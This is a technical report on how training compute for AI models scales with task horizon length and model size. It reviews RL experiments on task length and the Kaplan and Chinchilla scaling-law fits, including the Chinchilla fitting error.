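Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The fit uses only success rates and human times, not training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 10^26 would have the same time horizon if they passed the same tasks equally often.

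METR would count a programming task that takes a person eight hours as an eight-hour task. But if a developer rewarded the model during training for each test its code passed, and a test came every five minutes, the effective horizon could be about five minutes. An estimator who put eight hours into Cotra's formula would then overestimate the compute by a factor of 96.

A model from a single training run also has different time horizons for different types of task. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. The estimates are imprecise even for software. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

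The time a task takes humans is not a consistent measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although each is a tenfold increase.

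Forecasters can still plot time horizons against training compute, and one such comparison found that models trained with ten times the compute can do tasks roughly five times as long. This pattern can't confirm or refute the horizon length hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about models of the same size learning different tasks.

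## Experiments on how training cost grows with task length

To test the horizon length hypothesis properly, researchers would have to train models of the same size on tasks that differ only in how long feedback takes to arrive. Experiments so far have used games, puzzles and logic problems, and most also change something besides length.

### A digit task with an adjustable horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman at OpenAI ran the first direct test in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They trained models on three simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labeling handwritten digits.

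In the toy task, the model sees a new random digit at every step and immediately gets a point if it labels the digit correctly. Its answer has no effect on later digits, so the true horizon is a single step. Hilton and colleagues then made the training algorithm behave as if the horizon were longer. The algorithm credited each point to earlier labels as well as the one that earned it, with less credit for those further back. This extra credit only adds noise, because the earlier labels did not help earn the point. A setting called h controlled how far back the credit reached, and the researchers varied it from 1 to 256. At h = 256, a label gets 46 per cent as much credit for a point won 100 steps later as for its own.

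They worked out how much noise to expect. Simplified to single numbers, the result is:

**variance of an update ≈ S + C × (h + 1/h − 2)**

S is the noise that the task would have anyway, and C measures the noise from crediting the wrong actions. The bracket is zero when h is 1, about 8 when h is 10 and 98 when h is 100, so beyond the shortest horizons it grows in a straight line. Doubling the number of samples in a batch halves the variance, which means that a developer can cancel the extra noise with proportionally more samples. The number of samples needed to reach a given score should therefore be a fixed part plus a part proportional to the horizon:

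**samples ≈ A + B × h**

The results fit this fairly well. Hilton and colleagues trained networks covering a 512-fold range of sizes and counted the steps each took to reach 99 per cent accuracy. The counts stayed close to a straight line, except in the larger networks and at the shortest horizons, where the count even fell as h rose. The researchers suspect poorly chosen training settings caused this.

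A fixed part of the cost greatly changes any extrapolation from short tasks. The table uses an invented task in which A is 1,000,000 samples and B is 10,000. It compares the cost under this rule with the estimate of a forecaster who measures the cost at a horizon of one step and assumes that cost is strictly proportional to the horizon.

| Horizon, steps | Fixed part plus proportional part | Strict proportionality | Overestimate |
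|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million | 1.01 million | none |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 10.1 million | 9× |
| 100 | 2 million | 101 million | 51× |
| 1,000 | 11 million | 1.01 billion | 92× |
| 100,000 | 1.001 billion | 101 billion | 101× |

Once the horizon is much longer than A/B (100 steps here), making it ten times longer takes almost ten times as many samples. But the forecaster's figure stays about 100 times too high, because almost all the samples measured at one step belonged to the fixed part. Cotra's formula has the same weakness, because it multiplies a number of samples based partly on short-horizon training runs by the full horizon. Nobody knows how large the fixed part is for realistic tasks, so the size of this error is unknown.

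The toy task also leaves out difficulties that would increase the compute needed for training. The model gets a reward at every step and never has to search for a way to earn one, whereas a model that builds a program may get no reward until the whole program works. Cotra's effective horizon length is meant to include the effects of rare and noisy rewards, while h measures only how far back the algorithm spreads credit.

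Hilton and colleagues also used video games as a rougher check on whether training needs vary as much as Cotra assumed. Because game scores rise unevenly with skill, they rated each model by the least compute that any model of its type would have needed to reach the same score. By this measure, to use compute efficiently, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task with h set to 1. Earlier work had found a difference of only about 20 times between predicting images and predicting text. A longer horizon could explain much of the Dota gap, but the game is also harder to learn in other ways, so the 2,000 figure is not a measurement of the horizon.

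### Longer puzzles with the same rules

Kim, Cho and colleagues at Microsoft and Yonsei University tried to make tasks longer without making the individual decisions harder. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), they used RL to train language models on controlled tasks that shared the same rules and reasoning but required different numbers of actions. In Sudoku, they could lengthen the task by leaving more cells empty. They also used Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding blocked cars out of the way, and a web navigation task. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and they checked the results on a version with 4 billion parameters, according to labindex, an index of AI papers.

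Training on the shorter puzzles improved the model steadily, but on longer ones its performance suddenly collapsed. According to Kim and colleagues, it collapsed because, as puzzles get longer, successful attempts become rarer and giving every move the same credit or blame adds more noise.

The researchers fixed much of this by shortening the horizon. They let the model take several actions at once, such as filling in three cells per turn, so that 30 cells could take 10 decisions instead of 30. They also divided the puzzle into subgoals and rewarded the model for each. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, gives completing one three-by-three block as an example of a subgoal. It also notes that the model did better when it could choose how many actions to group than when the number was fixed.

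According to WisPaper, a model trained this way on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could also solve longer puzzles with 45. It still struggled when a puzzle needed a reasoning technique that had not come up in training.

The collapse is evidence that task length alone can disrupt training, but it doesn't measure how much compute a longer task needs. If training has collapsed, no multiple of the original compute will fix it, but changing how the model enters its moves may fix it with little extra compute. The horizon here depended on the developer's choice of actions and rewards, so an estimator who treats it as a property of Sudoku would miss this possibility.

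The growth of training cost with task length may also depend on the training algorithm. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) presents experiments on Sudoku puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. On the longest puzzles, the model took more and more unnecessary turns as training with GRPO, a common RL method, went on, but it stayed close to the minimum when trained with the paper's own method.

Another experiment found much weaker transfer from short tasks to long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), models learned office-style workflows of 4, 8 and 16 steps by imitating correct examples. After training on four-step workflows, Qwen3-1.7B completed every four-step task, a quarter of the eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. Training directly on the longer workflows improved the results.

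That study also shows how hard it is to compare task lengths fairly. A fixed budget of 800 example actions covers 200 workflows of four steps but only 50 of 16 steps. Holding the number of workflows constant instead gives the model four times as many example actions for the longer tasks.

### Rewards partway through

If long waits for feedback increase the compute needed for training, intermediate rewards should help most on the longest tasks. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) supports this with experiments on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. With ordinary GRPO, 39 to 47 per cent of attempts on the household tasks were partly successful but got the same zero reward as complete failures. With milestone rewards, the model could learn from 82.0 per cent of attempts, up from 23.7 per cent. The improvement in performance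 over GRPO grew with task length, from 26 to 74 per cent. These are gains in success rather than savings in compute, so they support the direction of the effect but don't provide an exponent for how compute grows with task length.

Experiments that limit how long an agent may work give less clear evidence. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents learned more slowly with a limit of 20 steps than with shorter limits. The longer limit still led to better results on a complicated content management site, where the agent had to explore, but made little difference on a simpler forum. In *Long-MDR*, a research agent allowed 75 turns from the start did about as well early on as one limited to 25, then got worse with further training. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the horizon, because a higher limit changes what an agent can do as well as how long it waits for feedback.

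### Deeper proofs

To measure how training compute grows with task length, researchers have to train models to the same score at several lengths and record the compute each time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial logic problems in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*. In each problem, the model gets a list of facts and rules about made-up properties and has to choose which of four statements follows from them. A program builds a proof for each statement and breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule. The depth of a proof is the number of successive inferences from the facts to the conclusion.

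They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using RL that rewarded only the final answer. For each depth, they counted the training updates it took to reach 90 per cent accuracy on new problems. The results closely fitted a power law:

**training cost ∝ depth^γ**

Doubling the depth would double the training needed if γ were 1 and quadruple it if γ were 2. Wang and colleagues found that γ depended on the kinds of logical rule in the problems. Their simplest problems used only "if–then" rules, such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal". On these, the model needed 12 updates at a depth of 16, 27 at a depth of 32 and 53 at a depth of 64, so the number of updates grew nearly in proportion to depth. They then added other kinds of rule one at a time.

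| Rules allowed | γ, counting updates | γ, counting FLOP | Compute for twice the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | 1.05 | 1.44 | 2.7× |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 2.26 | 4.8× |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 2.26 | 4.8× |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | 2.62 | 6.1× |
| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | 3.12 | 8.7× |

Wang and colleagues prefer to count updates, which separates how quickly the model learns from how much text it processes. A forecaster needs to count FLOP, because each update takes more compute on deeper problems, which have longer prompts and lead to longer answers. Measured in FLOP, even the simplest problems have an exponent of 1.44, so ten times the depth would take 28 times the compute. With every kind of rule included, the same increase in depth would take about 1,300 times the compute.

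Neither wordiness nor prompt length explained the differences. The problems with more kinds of rule are wordier, so the researchers added empty phrases such as "and True" to the simplest problems. This barely changed the training cost, and the exponent stayed close to 1. An "if–then" problem of depth 96 took about 3,000 tokens to state and 80 updates to learn, while a "for all" problem of depth 8 took 744 tokens to state and 98 updates to learn.

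The exponent also changed with the training method. On problems with "and", Wang and colleagues compared three RL algorithms and got exponents from 1.65 to 2.05. The order of the problems mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In their curriculum, the model started with proofs up to eight steps deep, and the limit rose by four steps whenever the model got 70 per cent of its training problems right.

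| Training order, problems with "and" | γ, counting updates | Updates for ten times the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 1.33 | 21× |
| All depths mixed from the start | 1.70 | 50× |
| Deepest problems only | 2.36 | 229× |

The curriculum helped less with the full set of rules, where it reduced the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30. For a tenfold increase in depth, that would halve the number of updates. Models trained on the full set could also solve proofs somewhat deeper than those in training, but their accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth.

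These are the best available curves of how training compute grows with task length, but they cover a short range. The deepest proofs with the full set of rules had 14 steps, and most of the curves use only one training run per depth. Wang and colleagues describe the power law as a summary of what they observed and caution against assuming it holds at much greater depths. A power law fit better than an exponential in all five settings, which is reassuring because exponential growth would quickly make training for long tasks impractical.

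### Chains of short problems

The theory in *h1* predicts exponential growth for a model that trains only on full-length tasks. The paper's experiments use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers linked up to five problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next, and rewarded the model only if the last answer was right. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 200 updates at each chain length, starting with single problems. They compared this curriculum with other training orders that used the same compute.

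| Training | 1 problem | 2 linked | 3 linked | 5 linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

The curriculum was clearly better for chains, but the model still failed at nine out of ten of the longest chains. The curriculum also improved the model's performance on some other tasks, such as AIME 2024, where its score rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent.

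Before training, the model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69 per cent of pairs, but it solved only 35 per cent. Evidently it had trouble keeping track of results from one problem to the next, and training on single problems did little to help.

In the simplified model behind the paper's theory, the clarity of an update is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time would therefore need about 23,000 times as many attempts at a 50-step task as at a five-step one to get an equally clear update, and each update would improve the model less.

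With a curriculum, the model has nearly mastered the first 49 steps before it has to learn the fiftieth. It therefore reaches the fiftieth step in a reasonable share of attempts, and the batch only has to grow in proportion to the length of the final task. A 50-step task would then need ten times as many attempts per update as a five-step task. If each stage of the curriculum needed about the same number of updates, the 50-step task would also need ten times as many updates, and so 100 times as many attempts in total. Each attempt would be ten times as long, so training would use 1,000 times as many tokens. A curriculum could thus turn exponential growth into roughly cubic growth, which is still much steeper than proportional growth.

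The proof assumes that the skill needed at each depth has its own parameters and that the model does not forget earlier steps. Real networks share parameters between skills, so practice on short tasks might either help more than the proof implies or interfere with what the model has learned.

Wang and colleagues got a power law even when they trained only on the deepest problems, where *h1* predicts exponential growth. The scoring may be part of the reason. A model that guesses among four statements is right a quarter of the time, so some of its attempts are always rewarded, but it will almost never guess the number at the end of a chain. However, rewarding lucky guesses also rewards bad reasoning, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. The difference matters for forecasts because a model can rarely succeed at a long practical task, such as getting a large program to work, by guessing.

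### When more training stops helping

A cost curve is based on the assumption that enough compute will get the model to the required score. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found that this assumption can fail in offline RL, where a model learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour.

Researchers trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks included rearranging cubes, solving a button puzzle and walking a humanoid through a maze. All four methods failed completely on the hardest cube task, and success rates often levelled off well below 100 per cent despite the extra data. Enlarging the network 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

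Park and colleagues blame the way many of these methods estimate how good a situation is. The model bases its estimate for one step on its estimate for the next, so errors build up along the chain. They tested this on a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions, where one wrong choice sends the model back to the start. As the lock grew longer, a method that looked one step ahead got worse faster than one that looked 64 steps ahead. With 4,096 positions, looking 64 steps ahead cuts the chain to 64 links. Similar ways of shortening the horizon also improved results on the robot tasks, without a larger network.

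The RL methods used by Wang and colleagues and in *h1* score whole attempts directly, so they avoid this build-up of errors. The robot results are therefore weak evidence about the cost of training language models, but they show that a longer horizon can make a training method fail in a way that more data will not fix.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model trained only on short segments of a task may be unable to tell the best strategy from a worse one, even with unlimited data. If the benefit of a choice appears only after the segment ends, the segment contains no evidence of it. Some long tasks may therefore have no adequate short version.

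The model itself can also limit the task length that training reaches. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) covers reasoning that a model does without writing out the steps. A curriculum enabled Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to reach 98 per cent accuracy on problems that required it to look up to 256 steps ahead. But the depth that models reached followed an exponential curve that flattens towards a maximum. On such a curve, getting from 90 to 99 per cent of the maximum takes as much compute as getting from zero to 90 per cent, and no amount of compute would take the model past the maximum. Models that write out their reasoning may not face the same limit, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign of one at the depths they trained on.

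### How far the results support proportional growth

Only Hilton and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured how much training a fixed score takes at different lengths.

| Study | What the researchers lengthened | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues | How far back credit reached, 1 to 256 steps | Samples grew as a fixed part plus a proportional part |
| Wang and colleagues | Depth of proof, up to 96 steps | Compute grew as depth to the power of 1.44 to 3.12 |
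| *h1* | Chains of one to five problems | No cost curve; only the curriculum clearly helped on long chains |
| Kim and colleagues | Number of actions in a puzzle | No cost curve; training collapsed on long puzzles |
| Park and colleagues | Robot tasks, and locks of 256 to 4,096 positions | No cost curve; extra data often stopped helping |

Hilton and colleagues found that training cost grew less than proportionally with task length at first and proportionally later. Wang and colleagues found faster growth throughout. The two results are compatible because the experiments made training harder in different ways. In Hilton's digit task, the model still got a reward at every step and the task never changed. In Wang's logic problems, the model got one reward per answer, and deeper proofs required more reasoning as well as more writing.

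Neither result gives a general rule. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how RL methods assign credit, concludes that no universal multiplier based on the horizon alone determines how noisy the updates are. The noise also depends on how the actions are related and what the algorithm compares each reward with. Even on the digit task, the fixed and proportional parts varied with model size and target score. Strict proportionality is best treated as a convenient middle assumption. It gives estimates that are too high where a large fixed part dominates and too low where a model gets a single reward for a long and intricate task.

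The choice of exponent greatly changes compute estimates over the range of horizons that forecasters care about. If the horizon rises from one second to 28 hours, compute would rise 100,000 times with an exponent of 1, 16 million times with an exponent of 1.44, and about 4 × 10^15 times with an exponent of 3.12. The last figure is not a reliable forecast, because it extrapolates a curve fitted to proofs of at most 14 steps across five orders of magnitude and assumes that a developer would keep using a compute-intensive method instead of adding intermediate rewards. Proof depth is also a different unit from Cotra's subjective seconds, so the exponents can't be used directly in her formula.

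The models in these experiments are small too. Wang and colleagues repeated some of their work on a model with 8 billion parameters and measured how the number of updates grew with prompt length. The exponents were lower than for the 4-billion-parameter model in all five settings. For problems with "and", for example, the exponent fell from 2.09 to 1.86. If exponents kept falling as models got larger, results from small models would overstate how quickly the cost grows for large ones. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and frontier models may have a hundred times as many active parameters.

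Almost all the tasks also have exact rules and a program that can check the answer within seconds. The experiments don't show what happens when results take months to arrive or depend partly on luck, or when people disagree about whether the work was good.

### A more direct measurement

A better experiment would keep the task fixed and change only when the model gets its reward. Suppose a model must complete a data-processing job of 256 steps, each of which a program can check. One group of models would get a reward after every step, and other groups after every 4, 16 or 64 steps, or only at the end. Every model would take the same final test without intermediate help. The researchers would record the compute each group needed to reach, say, 80 per cent success.

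They would repeat this with several sizes of model. Five reward schedules, four sizes and three runs of each combination make 60 training runs. The researchers could then fit:

**log(compute) = c + s × log(H) + b × log(P)**

H is the time between rewards, P is the number of parameters, and c is a constant. Strict proportionality predicts that s is 1. The full hypothesis also predicts that s is the same for every model size and that b is the same for every reward schedule. If larger models had a smaller s, forecasters could not treat the horizon as a separate multiplier.

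The schedules would have to cover a wide range of horizons. In the invented example with a fixed part of 1,000,000 samples, raising the horizon from 10 to 1,000 steps increases the number of samples only tenfold, so s would appear to be 0.5. From 1,000 to 100,000 steps, s would appear to be 0.98. A researcher who tested only the lower range would wrongly conclude that the number of samples needed for long tasks grows with the square root of their length.

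Giving rewards less often both delays feedback and gives the model less information, so the experiment should separate the two effects. One group of models could receive all 256 scores at the end of the job, while another received only a single pass or fail. Since the delay would be the same for both groups, any difference in training compute would come from the amount of information. Further runs could compare a curriculum of increasingly long tasks with training on full-length tasks from the start, and pretrained models with models trained from scratch.

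The settings for each run would need careful tuning. Hilton and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of each update) for many compute budgets, and they warn that this may have distorted their exponents. A schedule that suited frequent rewards better than rare ones would make training compute appear to grow faster with task length than it really does.

Cotra's definition suggests a test that takes less compute because it avoids training to completion. Researchers could take a partly trained model, change its parameters slightly, and count how much data each version must process before they can tell which is better. If the two versions succeed at 50 and 52 per cent of tasks, each would need about 5,000 attempts for the gap to be twice its standard error. Repeating the comparison with different reward schedules would show how the horizon changes. Researchers would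 have to run the test at several stages of training, because Hilton and colleagues suspect that the horizon lengthens as a model masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

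## Choosing how much data a larger model needs

The effective horizon length sets how much a model must process for each sample. A forecaster also has to decide how many samples the model needs. For a system hundreds of times larger than any existing model, that number has to come from a formula, usually a power law:

**D = K × P^a**

D is the number of samples (tokens, for text), P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant. The exponent a sets how quickly the data grows as the model grows.

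| a | In words | Data for ten times the parameters | Compute for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Data grows with the square root of model size | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.8 | Data grows more slowly than the model, so each parameter gets fewer samples | 6.3× | 63× |
| 1 | Data grows in step with the model | 10× | 100× |

A larger model does not strictly need more data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares this to a telescope, where either a wider aperture or a longer exposure brings out finer detail. Researchers call the split that gives the lowest loss "compute-optimal", and the amount of data in that split changes with model size.

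### Kaplan's law and the Chinchilla correction

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and several co-authors published the first widely used estimate of how much data a larger language model needs. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, and the amount of data as compute to the power of 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model more than five times larger and slightly less than double the training text. This makes a about 0.37 in the formula above.

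Two years later, Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. That makes a equal to 1, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, or roughly one token per parameter.

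Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws differ more as compute grows. With 1,000 times the compute, the optimal model under Kaplan's law is 155 times larger and trained on 6.5 times the data, while under Hoffmann's law both increase about 32-fold.

### A mistake inside the correction

Hoffmann and co-authors estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, they fixed the compute and varied the size, and they fitted a formula for the loss, L:

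**L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β**

E is the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from too little data. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens neither raises nor lowers the loss. This happens when αA/P^α equals βB/D^β, which makes D proportional to P^(α/β). The exponent a is therefore α/β, so a small error in α or β changes it.

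The first two approaches pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, but the fitted formula implied about 70 for a model of Chinchilla's size. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy to the fitting software. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula. Their version gave about 20 tokens per parameter, matching the first two approaches.

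The software searches for the parameter values that give the smallest error and stops when further improvement looks negligible. Hoffmann's team had averaged the error over the training runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the search stopped too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed the mistake.

Stopping the search early also made the result look far too certain. To measure uncertainty, the team refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data, but each search stopped close to where it started, so the estimates barely differed. The published interval for the exponent linking model size to compute ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

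The paper also introduced an error by rounding the fitted value of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this changes the part of the predicted loss due to limited data by 13 per cent.

The next table uses the unrounded values from both fits to calculate the best number of tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Original fit (a = 1.19) | Corrected fit (a = 0.95) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 29 | 23 | 1.3× |
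| 7 × 10^10 (Chinchilla) | 66 | 18 | 3.6× |
| 10^12 | 109 | 16 | 6.7× |
| 10^14 | 262 | 13 | 20× |

The fits nearly agree at a billion parameters, which is well inside the range of the experiments. For a model the size of a brain, their answers differ by a factor of 20, even though they are based on largely the same training runs. Even the corrected fit leaves some doubt about a, because its standard error implies an 80 per cent interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.04, which includes 1 but not 0.8.

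### What Kaplan's count left out

Hoffmann's team blamed the conflict with Kaplan's results on the earlier study's learning-rate schedule. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan had left out the embedding parameters, mainly the table that converts tokens into numbers, and had studied models small enough for the omission to matter. Those models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings.

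By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings make up 83 per cent of a model that has a million other parameters, half of one that has ten million, and under 5 per cent of one that has a billion. Going from one million to ten million is a tenfold increase by Kaplan's count, but the full model grows only 3.5-fold. If data should grow in proportion to the full model, it also grows 3.5-fold, and a researcher using Kaplan's count would conclude that a is about 0.55 when the true value is 1.

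Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's law over Kaplan's range of model sizes, leaving out embeddings as Kaplan did. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they left them out.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets and then corrected it step by step. They attribute the gap between Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's to uncounted computation in the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises), and training settings that did not suit every model size. Pearce and Song saw only a small effect from training settings, but this is weak evidence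 because their test models were so small. Both teams arrived at Chinchilla's exponent, and neither found that learning-rate decay explained the gap.

### Why fits go wrong

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both published a wrong exponent despite their expertise and funding. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), by Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reviews how this happens. It includes a toy simulation in which readers can change how precisely the losses are recorded, how noisy they are and which range of training runs goes into the fit. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese news account of the review, slight changes to these settings produce completely different curves and resource forecasts.

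Suppose, as an invented example, that limited data adds 0.46 to a model's loss at 10 billion tokens and 0.20 at 100 billion. The ratio between them is 2.3, so β is 0.36. If the fit makes E too low by 0.05, about 2 per cent of the total loss, that 0.05 is counted as loss from limited data. The two figures become 0.51 and 0.25, their ratio falls to 2.0 and β falls to 0.31. If α is 0.35, a rises from 0.97 to 1.13. Over five orders of magnitude of model size, that would multiply the data requirement by about six.

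Adding a run at one billion tokens, where the effect of limited data is larger, would reduce the error in β by about a quarter. It also helps to vary the number of tokens per parameter, because if every model in a study gets the same number, size and data rise together and their effects on the loss are hard to separate. In experiments from *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), fits to such runs predicted loss poorly at other ratios. Chinchilla's formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's explained 50 per cent.

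The analyst's choices affect the answer even when the data are good. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that fitting the losses and fitting their logarithms gave different estimates from the same 217 Chinchilla runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure for fitting the loss formula, which starts searches from 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result, because a single search can settle on a poor one. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed scaling-law research and found that the equation, training setup and optimisation method vary between studies, and that each may affect the fitted law.

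Chinchilla's formula may also be too simple, since it treats the effects of model size and data as separate. *Skaling* (2026) presents a law that links them. On one large set of runs, this law cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds compared with Chinchilla's formula, but it made little difference far outside the fitted range.

None of this has overturned the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered the parameter counts in Chinchilla's data and found that the main results held despite sizeable errors. The most harmful errors were systematic ones and those that added a constant amount to every model's count. Adding a constant changes a small model's count by a much larger percentage than a large model's, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

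### How far the exponent has to stretch

The error that a wrong exponent causes in a forecast depends on how much larger the model is than the ones researchers have measured. For a model with 10^14 parameters, raising a by 0.1 while K stays fixed multiplies the estimated data by 10^(0.1 × 14), or about 25.

That calculation exaggerates the uncertainty. K is the amount of data the formula gives for a model with one parameter, so keeping K fixed while changing a means extrapolating from that model across 14 orders of magnitude. This also changes the estimate for models that researchers have already trained. At 10^9 parameters, the same change in a would multiply the data by eight, which the Chinchilla experiments rule out.

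A forecaster who changes a should therefore refit K so that the law still passes through the measured models. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter at 10^9 parameters.

| a | Refitted K | Samples at 10^9 parameters | Samples at 10^14 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 630,000 | 2 × 10^10 | 6.3 × 10^12 |
| 0.8 | 1,260 | 2 × 10^10 | 2.0 × 10^14 |
| 0.9 | 159 | 2 × 10^10 | 6.3 × 10^14 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 × 10^10 | 2.0 × 10^15 |

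Raising a by 0.1 now multiplies the data by 10^(0.1 × 5), or about 3, because only five orders of magnitude separate the measured models from the forecast. Reliable measurements at 10^12 parameters would reduce the factor to 1.6. Cotra's constants happen to fit the Chinchilla result at a billion parameters, where they give 27 tokens per parameter. But for her brain-sized model they give about two, a ninth of what a constant ratio of 20 would require.

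Published exponents range from about 0.3 to 1.6. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* estimated by mental arithmetic that, with this spread, the number of samples in Cotra's forecast could be anywhere from 10^7 to 10^24, a range of 17 orders of magnitude. Refitting K at 10^9 parameters would narrow the range, but only to 6.5 orders.

The post's author put the probability that a is 1 at more than 50 per cent, despite the scatter in the estimates. Many of the odd values come from older experiments on images, video and other data, which probably suffered from the same kinds of mistake as Kaplan's. Theory also gives some support for 1. For certain simple networks, the loss falls with the square root of both size and data, which makes α and β equal. It is unknown whether this holds for long tasks, because the careful measurements all concern predicting text.

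### Why developers depart from the optimal ratio

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers also use compute to run the model after release. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30 per cent more compute than training Chinchilla, but processing each token for customers would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for customers.

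There is a practical limit to making up for a smaller model with more data. A model with a quarter of Chinchilla's parameters would need about 29 trillion tokens and five times the training compute to reach the same loss. Developers can still predict the results of training past the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) used small runs to predict the loss of a model trained at 32 times that ratio.

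Developers of models with public weights have gone well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. The token counts below are the developers' own.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba, 2025) | 4 billion | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 9,000 | 9,000 |
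| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22 billion | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | 32 billion | 1 trillion | about 30 trillion | 950 | 30 |

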